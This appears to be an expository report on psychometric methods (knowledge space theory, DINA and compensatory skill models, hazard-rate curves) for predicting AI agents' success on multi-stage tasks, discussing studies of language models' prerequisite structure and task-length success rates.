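A *knowledge state* is the set of items that a person or agent has mastered. If a state contains an item, it must also contain all of that item's prerequisites. The *knowledge structure* is the collection of all possible states, and it always includes the empty state and the full domain. The example has six states.

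| Knowledge state | Read | Repair | Average | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Read, Repair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Read, Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Read, Repair, Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The other ten combinations of the four items break a prerequisite. For example, no agent can master Average without Read. Two of the six states have a total score of 2, so the total no longer shows which items an agent has mastered.

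If Repair were also a prerequisite for Average, the state with only Read and Average would disappear. The remaining five states would form a Guttman scale, which has no branches. A domain of n items has n + 1 states if the items form a single chain and 2ⁿ if there are no prerequisites. *Nonparametric Item Response Theory Axioms and Properties Under Nonlinearity* (Ünlü, 2007) describes two ways later researchers loosened Guttman's model. Mokken and others kept the single order and made the answers probabilistic, while knowledge space theory does not require one.

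### Items with alternative prerequisites

A partial order gives each item only one set of prerequisites, which is often too strict. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a student who can solve three linear equations with three unknowns. The student may have used determinants, inverted a matrix, or added and subtracted the equations, and the correct answer doesn't show which.

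Knowledge space theory allows an item to have several alternative sets of prerequisites. In one example, a student can learn to multiply decimals after learning to multiply either whole numbers or fractions. The possible knowledge states then include "whole numbers and decimals" and "fractions and decimals", but not "decimals" alone. This is useful for modelling agents, which often have more than one way to reach a result.

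A *knowledge space* is a knowledge structure in which combining any two states gives another state. Falmagne and colleagues justify this rule by imagining students who work together until one of them has learned everything the others know. They also give a counterexample in which one problem needs skills a and b, another needs c and d, and a third needs a and c. Anyone who can solve the first two has all four skills and can also solve the third, so no one can be in a state that contains only the first two. They accept a few impossible states like this because the rule makes the mathematics simpler.

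Evaluators should be more careful about combining states. If one agent has mastered the early stages of an attack and another the later ones, the theory allows for an agent that has mastered both, but such an agent may not exist yet.

### Finding a state from a few answers

When the structure is known and nobody slips or guesses, a single answer can show whether an agent has mastered several items. An agent that passes Review must have mastered the other three items, and an agent that fails Read has mastered none of the four.

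The best item to test next is the one that comes closest to dividing the remaining states in half. Five of the six states contain Read and only one contains Review, so testing either first would probably reveal little. Three contain Repair, which makes it a good first test. If the agent passes Repair, three states remain. Testing Average then either identifies the state or leaves two, which Review can separate. If the agent fails Repair, testing Average also either identifies the state or leaves two, which Read can separate. So two or three tests are enough to determine the results of all four.

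The saving is much larger in big domains. ALEKS, a teaching system based on the theory, has been used by millions of students. According to Doignon and Falmagne, beginning algebra has up to 650 problem types and many millions of possible states, and ALEKS can find a student's state with 25 to 35 questions.

To check these inferences, ALEKS gives each student one extra question and leaves the answer out of the assessment. Across 125,786 assessments, the correlation between the predicted and actual result was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The prediction is useful, but students often miss questions it says they can answer, or correctly answer ones it says they can't. Evaluators with expensive tests would also like to run fewer of them, but they would first need a structure that fits AI agents.

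### Careless errors and lucky guesses

Real answers don't always match the underlying state, so Falmagne and Doignon added probabilities in 1988. In their *basic local independence model*, each item i has a careless error rate βᵢ, the chance of failing the item despite having mastered it. It also has a lucky guess rate ηᵢ, the chance of passing without having mastered it. Let K be the knowledge state and R the set of items passed. The probability of seeing R is

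P(R) = Σ π(K) × P(R | K)

where the sum covers all possible states and π(K) is the share of test-takers in state K. Stefanutti, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the local identifiability of probabilistic knowledge structures*, write the second part as a product of four terms:

P(R | K) = ∏ βᵢ × ∏ (1 − βᵢ) × ∏ ηᵢ × ∏ (1 − ηᵢ)

The four products cover, in order, the items mastered but failed, mastered and passed, not mastered but passed, and not mastered and failed. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given state, a slip on one item does not make a slip on another more likely.

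Suppose an agent passes Read, Average and Review but fails Repair, a pattern that matches none of the six states. Let every careless error rate be 10% and every lucky guess rate 5%. If the agent has mastered everything, the chance of this result is 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3%. If it has mastered only Read and Average, it must have guessed its way through Review, and the chance is 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 3.8%. If all six states were equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 62% chance that the agent has mastered everything and about a 33% chance that it has mastered only Read and Average.

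In this model, each item's error rates are the same for every agent. Over repeated runs, all agents that have mastered Average should therefore pass it at the same rate, 1 − β, and all the others should pass it at the rate η. Suppose one agent passes Average in 25% of runs. Under the model, either it has mastered the item and makes careless errors 75% of the time, or it hasn't and guesses correctly 25% of the time. Neither description seems right. Agents often have success rates far from both 0 and 1, so all-or-nothing mastery may describe them poorly.

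High error rates can also hide a wrong structure. In *Recovering a Probabilistic Knowledge Structure by Constraining Its Parameter Space*, Stefanutti and Robusto (2009) simulated 1,000 test-takers answering 20 items, using a structure with 200 states. They fitted the correct structure and two random ones to the results, and repeated this 100 times for each level of noise. When the true error rates were all below 10%, the correct structure fitted best in 92 of the 100 data sets. When the rates could take any value up to 100%, it fitted best in only 31, about the same as picking one of the three at random. The wrong structures could fit well because results that contradicted them were counted as slips and guesses.

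Stefanutti and Robusto therefore recommend capping the estimated error rates at a low value, which helps unless the data are very noisy. Stefanutti and colleagues warn that even with the correct structure, different sets of error rates and state probabilities can sometimes predict exactly the same results. The model can then forecast scores well even though its estimate of who has mastered what means little.

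### Getting the prerequisites from experts or data

One way to decide which items are prerequisites for others is to ask experienced teachers. A teacher may find it hard to judge whether a long list of problems is a possible state, so Falmagne and colleagues ask the simpler question of whether a student who has just failed one problem is practically certain to fail another.

Each "yes" removes every state that contains the second problem but not the first. Some answers also follow from earlier ones. If failing A means failing B, and failing B means failing C, the question about A and C is unnecessary. In one application with 24 algebra problems, an expert had to answer only 196 of the 552 possible questions about pairs. This reduced the number of possible states from 16,777,216 to 949. Further questions, about students who fail several problems at once, reduced it to 312. The whole process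 took the expert about seven hours.

A wrong "no" keeps some impossible states and makes later tests less efficient, but a wrong "yes" removes a state that some people are in, so the test can never find it. Falmagne and colleagues add that experts disagree and that one expert's idea of "practically certain" may change from day to day. A more basic problem for AI agents is that, while teachers answer from years of watching students, security experts may assume that agents need skills in the order in which they learned them themselves.

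The other method is to infer the prerequisites from test results. Doignon and Falmagne use it for questions about several failures at once, because experts answer these less reliably. They estimate what share of the students who fail two particular items also fail a third, and they count the answer as "yes" if that share is above a chosen threshold.

Very hard items can cause this rule to find false prerequisites, just as they can inflate reproducibility. If 95% of agents fail a hard item that is unrelated to the others, about 95% of the agents that fail any other item will also fail the hard one. With a threshold of 90%, every other item in the test would look like a prerequisite for the hard item.

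Evaluators can't use full runs for this because, as with Guttman scales, the order of the steps would look like an order of skills. They need separate tests in which every agent attempts every item, and many test-takers. For the four-item example, the basic local independence model has eight error rates and five independent state probabilities to estimate, 13 values in total. Falmagne and colleagues had 497 high-school students for a test of just five problems, and found that nine of the 15 states in their starting structure could explain the results well. Ten AI models would be too few for such an analysis without further assumptions.

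### A test on eight language models

Applying knowledge space theory to AI requires that a model's skills have a stable structure. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared eight language models with 18,066 students on 4,118 school mathematics questions. The questions and the students' answers came from an existing dataset.

The prerequisites came from New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 concepts and how they depend on each other. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each question with the concepts it needs, usually one. Cui and colleagues counted one question as a prerequisite for another only if every concept in the first was a prerequisite for some concept in the second. On average, a question had 16.4 prerequisite questions.

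For each correct answer, they calculated the *prerequisite satisfaction ratio*, the share of that question's prerequisites that the same model or student also answered correctly. The table gives the average ratio over all correctly answered questions and the share of those questions with a ratio of 1. The last column gives that share for a smaller set of questions whose labels had passed a manual check.

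| | Accuracy | Average ratio | Perfect ratio, all questions | Perfect ratio, checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 0.353 | 8.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 0.618 | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 0.748 | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 0.820 | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 0.846 | 31.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 0.817 | 25.4% | 22.1% |
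| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 0.832 | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 0.925 | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| Students | 79.6% | 0.942 | 72.7% | 81.6% |

Five of the models were more accurate than the students or within three percentage points of them, but had far fewer perfect ratios. Cui and colleagues conclude that models often violate human prerequisites.

If a model's correct answers were scattered at random across the questions, its average ratio would roughly equal its accuracy. The four most accurate models had ratios almost equal to their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, answered 84.0% of all questions correctly and had an average ratio of 0.846. A correct answer from such a model therefore seems to give very little information about whether it can answer the supposed prerequisites. The comparison is rough, since prerequisite questions may be easier or harder than average. The students'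 ratio was well above their accuracy, as the theory predicts.

The perfect ratios are weaker evidence because occasional careless errors lower them sharply. A model that has mastered all 16 prerequisites of a question, but has a 5% chance of a careless error on each, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time. Cui and colleagues mention careless errors and lucky guesses but do not estimate them, so some of the apparent violations may be careless errors.

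The students may also have had an easier test. Each student attempted only some of the questions, and Cui and colleagues do not explain how they treated prerequisites that a student never saw. If they left these out, a student who attempted three prerequisites needed only three correct answers for a perfect ratio, while the models had to answer every prerequisite correctly.

In another experiment, the models saw three solved examples before each question. Examples of the same skill or with similar wording helped more than examples of prerequisite skills, and random examples often did as well as prerequisites. If models built on prerequisites as students do, the prerequisite examples should have helped most. With them, accuracy changed by −0.56 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B and +0.50 for Qwen3-80B. Each change is only about seven to ten answers out of 1,417, so it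 could easily be chance.

### Do the models share a structure of their own?

Models might violate human prerequisites and still share an order of their own. If so, a stronger model should be able to answer nearly everything a weaker one can. Cui and colleagues measured this with an overlap score, the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger model also got right.

A strong model will share many correct answers with any other model by chance, so they adjusted the score:

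adjusted overlap = (overlap − accuracy of stronger model) / (1 − accuracy of stronger model)

An adjusted overlap of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance, and 1 means the stronger model correctly answered every question the weaker one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini had an adjusted overlap of 0.38. Since GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 85%, it must have correctly answered about 91% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right, compared with 85% by chance. The openly available models overlapped more with each other, which Cui and colleagues think may reflect shared training data. Student groups of different ability had nearly perfect overlap.

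However, the comparison with students is unfair. Cui and colleagues divided the students into low, medium and high groups, leaving out the top 10%, and counted a question as mastered if more than half of a group's answers were correct. Averaging over thousands of students removes individual slips and gaps. If most weak students can answer a question, most strong students almost certainly can too. A fairer test would compare individual students with individual models, or give each model many attempts at every question and use its majority result. The low overlap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini does not depend on the comparison with students, but slips by either model could partly explain it.

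### How far to trust the labels

The prerequisite results depend on GPT-4.1-mini's labels. Cui and colleagues checked 400 of them by hand and found 317 (79.3%) correct. A prerequisite link needs correct labels on both questions. If errors are independent, only about 63% of pairs meet that condition, so a large share of the links may be wrong. On example problems from the New York standards, 72% of the labels the model gave were correct.

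Some labelling errors are subtle. One question asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road, with one every four metres and none at the ends. GPT-4.1-mini labelled it as a question about measuring length, but the difficulty is in counting the gaps and leaving out the ends, so a model could be good at measuring and still fail it.

Wrong links should lower the ratios of both students and models, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two groups. The gap also remained when Cui and colleagues used only the questions with checked labels. On those questions, Qwen3-80B was 25.9 percentage points behind the students on perfect ratios, compared with 24.5 on the full set. Label errors make the individual figures uncertain, but the main finding seems to hold.

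It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond school mathematics. Mathematics has unusually clear and well-documented prerequisites, so other subjects might show even more violations. But the New York standards also describe the order in which schools teach, and a language model doesn't learn in that order, so some of the violations may only mean that the teaching sequence isn't logically necessary. The eight models are also well behind the best current ones, and a model that answers almost everything correctly will satisfy almost every prerequisite, whatever its structure.

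### Task order and skill order

An agent needs access to a machine before it can move around inside a network, but it may have the skill to move around without the skill to get in. Evaluators who skip the later test because an agent failed the earlier one could miss a capability that would matter once a person or another agent supplied the access.

It is also risky to assume that an agent that passes the hardest stage can pass all the easier ones. If agents resemble the models in the mathematics study, that inference is unreliable and would make the forecast for the whole chain too high. Until someone has validated a prerequisite structure on agents, testing every stage is safer.

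An agent that has mastered every stage may still fail to complete the chain. With a careless error rate of 10% at each stage and no chance to retry, it would complete a 20-stage chain about 12% of the time.

Combining the stages may also be a skill in its own right. Stefanutti and Albert, in *Skill Assessment in Problem Solving*, treat joining sub-problems together as a separate mental operation. For an agent, this could include remembering what it found earlier and deciding when a stage is finished. Knowledge space theory can represent the difference by adding the whole task to the domain as a fifth item, with the four stages as its prerequisites. One possible state then contains all four stages but not the whole task. Only full runs can show whether an agent is in that state, so tests of the separate stages cannot replace them. (If the task has alternative routes, the four stages would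 be only one of several sets of prerequisites.)

It is unclear whether any public study has fitted a knowledge structure to the stages of an attack. *Cybench* and *ExploitBench* would be natural starting points because both report separate results for parts of a task, but neither estimates prerequisite relations or knowledge states.

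## Predicting whole tasks from skill profiles

Knowledge space theory describes an agent by the items it has mastered, but evaluators can't use it to predict how the agent will do on a new task until they have placed that task in the structure. Skill models explain mastery of items through underlying skills, which nobody observes directly. They describe an agent by the skills it has and a task by the skills it needs. If short tests reveal an agent's skills, evaluators can in principle predict whether it can complete a long task that combines them, even one that no agent has attempted.

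### Skills that presuppose other skills

The American psychologist Robert Gagné developed an early version of this idea in the 1960s for planning lessons. He started with a final task and asked which skills a learner must already have to perform it when given only instructions. He then asked the same question about each of those skills until he reached skills that all the learners had. The result is a *learning hierarchy*. For example, calculating monthly averages from a damaged table requires repairing the table and averaging its values, and both require reading a table.

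Gagné expected learners to fail at a higher skill until they had the lower skills, and to learn it fairly easily once they had all of them. Predicting performance on a whole task depends on the second claim, which is harder to defend if combining skills is itself a skill.

In 2004 Jacqueline Leighton, Mark Gierl and Stephen Hunka turned such hierarchies into a way of diagnosing individual students, the *attribute hierarchy method* ("attribute" means skill). Three skills can form eight profiles, but only five remain if reading is a prerequisite for repairing and averaging. The method predicts which questions a student with each remaining profile would answer correctly without slips or guesses, then compares a real student's answers with these patterns. *Using the Attribute Hierarchy Method to Make Diagnostic Inferences*, by Gierl, Wang and Zhou, applied it to algebra questions from the March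 2005 SAT and estimated how likely each student in a sample was to have each skill.

Ruling out profiles saves a lot of testing if the hierarchy is right. But the language models that Cui and colleagues tested often violated human prerequisites, so a hierarchy designed for students could rule out profiles that AI agents have.

### The DINA model

The DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") model turns a skill profile into a probability of success. Junker and Sijtsma (2000) describe it under this name in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT* and trace it to work from the 1970s and 1980s.

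The model starts with a table, called a *Q-matrix*, of which task needs which skill. Here is one for four small tasks with rainfall data:

| Task | Reading | Repairing | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a figure in a clean table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct a damaged table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average the figures in a clean table | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Produce averages from a damaged table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let qⱼₖ be the entry for task j and skill k, and let aₖ be 1 if the agent has skill k and 0 if it doesn't. The model then checks whether the agent has every skill the task needs:

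ηⱼ = ∏ aₖ^qⱼₖ

Any number to the power 0 counts as 1 here, so skills the task doesn't need don't affect the product. If the agent lacks even one skill the task needs, the product is 0. This makes DINA a *conjunctive model*, in which strength in one skill cannot make up for the lack of another.

Each task also has a slip rate sⱼ, the chance of failing despite having all the skills, and a guess rate gⱼ, the chance of passing without them. The probability of success is

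P(pass task j) = (1 − sⱼ)^ηⱼ × gⱼ^(1 − ηⱼ)

which equals 1 − sⱼ for an agent with all the skills and gⱼ for any other agent. These rates play the same part as the careless errors and lucky guesses in knowledge space theory, and DINA likewise treats results as independent once the agent's skills are known.

Suppose every slip rate is 10% and every guess rate is 5%, and an agent passes the first two tasks and fails the third. If the five profiles in the hierarchy were equally likely beforehand, there is now about an 85% chance that the agent has only reading and repairing, and about a 9% chance that it has all three skills. The forecast chance of passing the fourth task is 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 13%.

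Junker and Sijtsma warn against taking the words "slip" and "guess" literally. An agent can pass without the listed skills because the table is wrong or because it used another strategy, and it can fail despite having them because the task is badly worded. So in a test of AI agents, a high guess rate may indicate a route the evaluators overlooked.

Their example shows both this problem and the value of a profile. It uses data from 417 schoolchildren, who saw how neighbouring objects in a series compared and had to work out how two others compared. The nine tasks combined three kinds of object (sticks, disks and balls) with series of three, four or five objects. Children got credit only if they also explained their answers by deduction. Nobody got credit on two of the disk tasks, apparently because many children could see which disk was larger and didn't need to deduce it.

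The other seven tasks formed an excellent scale by Mokken's standard, with coefficients between 0.78 and 1.00. But a teacher couldn't tell from a child's total score, as they could from a profile of separate skills, whether the child had trouble reasoning about weight or remembering a third comparison.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to language models because mathematics questions with several steps often need several skills together. DINA seems a reasonable starting point for attack chains too, but it relies on an assumption about how skills combine, and other assumptions give very different forecasts.

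### When one skill can make up for another

In a *compensatory model*, strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. For example, someone who can't see a person's face clearly may still recognise them by voice.

To compare the two kinds of model, suppose both predict a 90% chance of success on the fourth rainfall task with all three skills and a 5% chance with none. The compensatory model here is logistic, so each skill adds the same amount to the log-odds of success.

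| Skills the agent has | Conjunctive (DINA) | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 90% |
| Two | 5% | 62% |
| One | 5% | 23% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

An agent that can read and repair but can't average has a 5% chance of completing the task under one model and a 62% chance under the other. The two models' predictions match for very strong and very weak agents, so evaluators need to test agents with uneven skill profiles to find out which model is right.

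DINA also gives the same forecast whether an agent lacks one skill or all three. A third kind of model, which Junker and Sijtsma attribute to the psychologist Susan Embretson, avoids this. It divides a task into subtasks, gives each its own ability and difficulty, and multiplies the probabilities of success. This is the product baseline with success rates calculated from estimated abilities instead of counted directly.

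### Predicting success from what a task demands

Skills and task demands both come in degrees, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used scales instead of a table of ones and zeros. They wrote instructions for rating questions from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up a scale. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters on a sample.

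Fifteen language models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a type of statistical model, on each language model's record to predict its success on individual questions. The inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

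| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Only how unusual, long and guessable a question is | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings clearly help, especially on new material, but the last row shows that three features unrelated to any one skill account for much of the predictive success. Predictions also became less accurate for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

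The random forest never uses the ability profile, so these figures don't test whether a profile predicts success. Zhou and colleagues tested that separately with a simple formula that subtracts the demand from the ability on each scale, converts each difference to a probability, and takes a kind of average of these probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly. The best version reached 0.757, apparently on the same questions used to produce the profiles.

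The formula can also be adjusted to give more weight to the weakest ability. Of the versions Zhou and colleagues report, an ordinary average most lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, and it scored 0.741. A geometric average, which gives low values more weight, scored 0.738. The best-scoring version gave low values a weight between these two. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that a few large shortfalls matter most, but differences this small are weak evidence for any way of combining skills. They did not report results for a strict minimum, which would use only the weakest ability.

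Forecasting a chain also requires accurate probabilities, but AUROC measures only how well they rank outcomes. Success rates predicted by the best version of the formula differed from observed rates by about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.01 for the random forest on familiar tasks. If each of four stages has a true success rate of 0.90 but a predicted rate of 0.79, multiplying the predictions gives a forecast of 0.39 for the chain, when the true rate is 0.66.

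Naming the skills can make predictions somewhat less accurate. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fitted profiles of 100 named skills to 3,811 language models. On new questions, its method had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for a rival method whose dimensions have no clear meaning. But its profiles hardly changed when the training was repeated, while the rival's changed almost completely. The average question was linked to only 1.5 skills, so the data contain limited evidence about how several skills combine.

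### Making the weakest skill count most

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, built on the same rating method but used a rule that can move smoothly from compensatory to conjunctive. For each skill a question needs, they calculate a *margin*, the agent's ability minus the demand. They then combine the margins with a *soft minimum*:

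z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(1/K) × Σ e^(−τmₖ)]

Here mₖ is the margin for skill k, K is the number of skills the question needs, and α is a constant. The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When τ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins, so a large margin on one skill can make up for a small margin on another. As τ grows, the result approaches the smallest margin.

Suppose the agent that can read and repair but can't average has margins of 3, 3 and −3, and α is zero. Averaging the margins gives a 73% chance of success. A soft minimum with τ = 1, the value Prunty and colleagues chose, gives 13%, and a strict minimum gives 5%.

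Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 using a simulation. They invented 20 agents with known profiles, generated answers for them, and tried to recover the profiles from the answers. With τ = 1, the average correlation between true and recovered abilities was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for plain averaging. The same formula generated and analysed the answers, so this shows that the method can recover a profile if agents follow the formula. It isn't evidence that real agents fail in this way, a question they leave to future work.

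In the simulation, an agent's answers showed which of its skills were stronger but not how strong it was overall, because raising every ability and lowering α by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The correlation for overall level was only 0.12 when each agent had its own α. It rose to 0.98 when all the agents shared one α, but the levels then only show how the agents in the study compare with each other.

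Prunty and colleagues then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions. They also asked 410 workers which abilities mattered most for their main activities. They scored how well each model suited each activity by taking a weighted geometric average of the model's abilities. This final step does not use the soft minimum. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities.

The scores are comparisons, and the study does not report how accurately they predict success on real work. The workers rated how important an ability is, not how much of it a task needs. Language ability is important for both a short email and a legal contract, but the contract requires far more of it. Most of the questions were short text problems, and the models answered them without the tools and memory that agents normally have.

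### What a profile leaves out of a chain

Neither study tested its profiles on chains of dependent stages, and both methods would need changes before they could forecast success on such chains. The most obvious change is to account for how many chances the agent has to fail. A soft minimum divides by the number of skills, so adding another skill with the same margin doesn't change the forecast. If an agent has a 90% chance on each of 20 skills, the formula gives 90% for a task that needs them all, whereas multiplying the chances gives 12%. The geometric average that Zhou and colleagues tried has the same problem.

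They do recognise the problem and call it *amalgamation*. A question made up of ten easy sums, all of which must be right, is much harder to pass than one sum, although it demands no more skill in arithmetic. They try to capture this with a rating for length, based on how long a competent person would need. The rating helps the random forest predict results, but a single rating does not show whether a question contains ten separate sums or ten steps that each use the previous answer.

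A list of required skills also omits the order in which a task uses them. Suppose one task is to repair a data table and then average its values, and another is to average a clean table and then repair a different one. Both require reading, repairing and averaging, so their skill lists are identical, but a bad repair makes the average wrong only in the first task.

The same example violates DINA's assumption that results are independent once the skills are known. A small error in the repaired table makes the later stages harder for an agent with any skill profile, as does the accumulated history described earlier.

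Separate tests also leave out most of the coordination between stages, such as remembering earlier results and deciding when a stage is finished. Prunty and colleagues tried to rate one such ability, *prospective memory* (remembering to do what one had planned), but left it out of the profiles because the ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash were essentially uncorrelated.

### Coordination as a further skill

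Supporters of skill models could reply by adding coordination to the table as another skill, needed for the whole task but not for the separate stages. Junker and Sijtsma did something similar with memory. Three of their six skills were the ability to keep the first two comparisons in mind, then a third, then a fourth. A child who could reason about length but couldn't keep a third comparison in mind would pass the task with three sticks and fail the one with four.

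Adding a column to the table is easier than showing that it stands for a real skill. Suppose many agents have mastered every stage of a chain, and 36% of them complete it. It may be that 40% of the agents can coordinate and succeed 90% of the time, while the others always fail. It could also be that all of them can coordinate and the chain has a slip rate of 64%. Results from one attempt per agent at a single chain fit both explanations equally well.

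Testing the agents on a second chain with different content helps show whether failures come from a lack of coordination skill or from independent slips. If coordination is a stable skill, the same agents should succeed on both chains, and about 32% of agents would complete both, compared with only about 13% if the failures are independent slips. But a high figure could have another cause, such as a step limit that always stops the slower agents.

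Evaluators could get stronger evidence by varying only how much coordination a task needs. In the rainfall task, some runs could include a checklist and a file that stores each result in the right format, while others, with the same stages and number of steps, include neither. An agent that lacks only coordination should do well on the separate stages and on the full task with these aids, but badly without them. If it fails even with the aids, the cause is probably something else, such as flawed work at an earlier stage.

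The children's tasks had the same advantage because they combined each kind of object with each length of series, so memory load could vary while the material stayed the same. Without such variation, skills are hard to tell apart. In the simulation by Prunty and colleagues, plain averaging was worst at recovering the three abilities that almost every question needed. Coordination is also hard to separate from other skills if it appears only in tasks that need all of them. Long tasks with trivial steps would help, and Sinha and colleagues used something close to this when they had models keep running totals.

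To test whether the new skill has predictive value, evaluators could estimate each agent's coordination from one set of chains and use it to forecast success on another set with different content. If the forecasts are no better than those from the stage success rates alone, "coordination" is only a new name for the horizon residual, the unexplained gap between predicted and observed success.

A skill profile stays fixed during a run, so even one that includes a well-measured coordination skill can't explain why the models that Sinha and colleagues tested did worse at the same additions after more errors. To capture that difference, evaluators would also have to represent the state the agent has reached, as the checkpoint simulator does.

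## When one step decides the result

Two agents can complete a chain equally often even if one is mediocre at every step and the other does almost every step well but usually gets stuck at one. The table gives invented conditional success rates for three agents on the rainfall task. The last column shows how often each agent would finish if evaluators supplied the correct monthly averages.

| Agent | Find the file | Repair the table | Calculate the averages | Write the report | Average stage score | End-to-end success | Success with averages supplied |
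|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% | 12% | 21% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 14% | 95% | 75% | 12% | 86% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 42% |

Agents A and B finish equally often, although B's average stage score is 16 percentage points higher. B and C have the same average, but C finishes more than twice as often. For a given average, the product of the stage rates is highest when the rates are all equal. Four stages that average 75% can therefore have any end-to-end rate from 32%, when each stage succeeds 75% of the time, down to zero, when three stages always succeed and the fourth never does.

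Calculating the averages is a *bottleneck step* for agent B, meaning that the step's low success rate accounts for most of B's end-to-end failures. Agent A has no bottleneck, so help with any single step improves its end-to-end success rate only modestly. Soft-minimum pooling, which gives most weight to the weakest skill, suits B better than A, because A fails mainly from having four chances to fail.

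Counting the failures at each stage can suggest a bottleneck that isn't there. In 100 runs, agent A would fail about 41 times at the first stage, finding the file, and then 24, 14 and 8 times at the later stages. Nearly half its failures occur at the first stage only because every run attempts it and few reach the last one. Evaluators should therefore look for bottlenecks in the conditional success rates, which count only the runs that reach each stage.

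### A constant chance of failure

The simplest account of long tasks has no special step at all. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is the *hazard rate*. If it is constant and T is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, the chance of completing a task of length t is

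S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete two-hour tasks 25% of the time.

Ord used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, security, reasoning and machine learning. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. If the hazard is constant, its success rate should be 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By the same formula, the task length for 99% success is one seventieth of the length for 50% success, or less than a minute for this model.

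Ord thought the most likely explanation was that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The formula gives the same result whether an hour of work counts as one subtask or six. But when the hazard per minute is constant, longer stages fail more often. Suppose an agent with a one-hour half-life attempts three 10-minute stages and one 90-minute stage. It passes each short stage 89% of the time and the long one 35% of the time, so the long stage looks like a bottleneck even though it is no harder per minute.

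Ord presented the constant rate as a rough starting point, and gave it up nine months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, and all were below 1. With k = 0.6, an agent would complete tasks of twice its 50% length about 35% of the time, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On tasks half as long as its 50% length, it would succeed 63% of the time instead of 71%.

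Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't show that the hazard falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard stays constant during each task. A falling hazard would help anyone building long chains, because an agent that survived the early stages would be less likely to fail in each later minute.

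Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 58% at one hour, 45% at two hours and 36% at four. If every task had the same constant hazard, 58% at one hour would imply 34% at two and 12% at four. The overall rate falls much more slowly than that, even though the hazard is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

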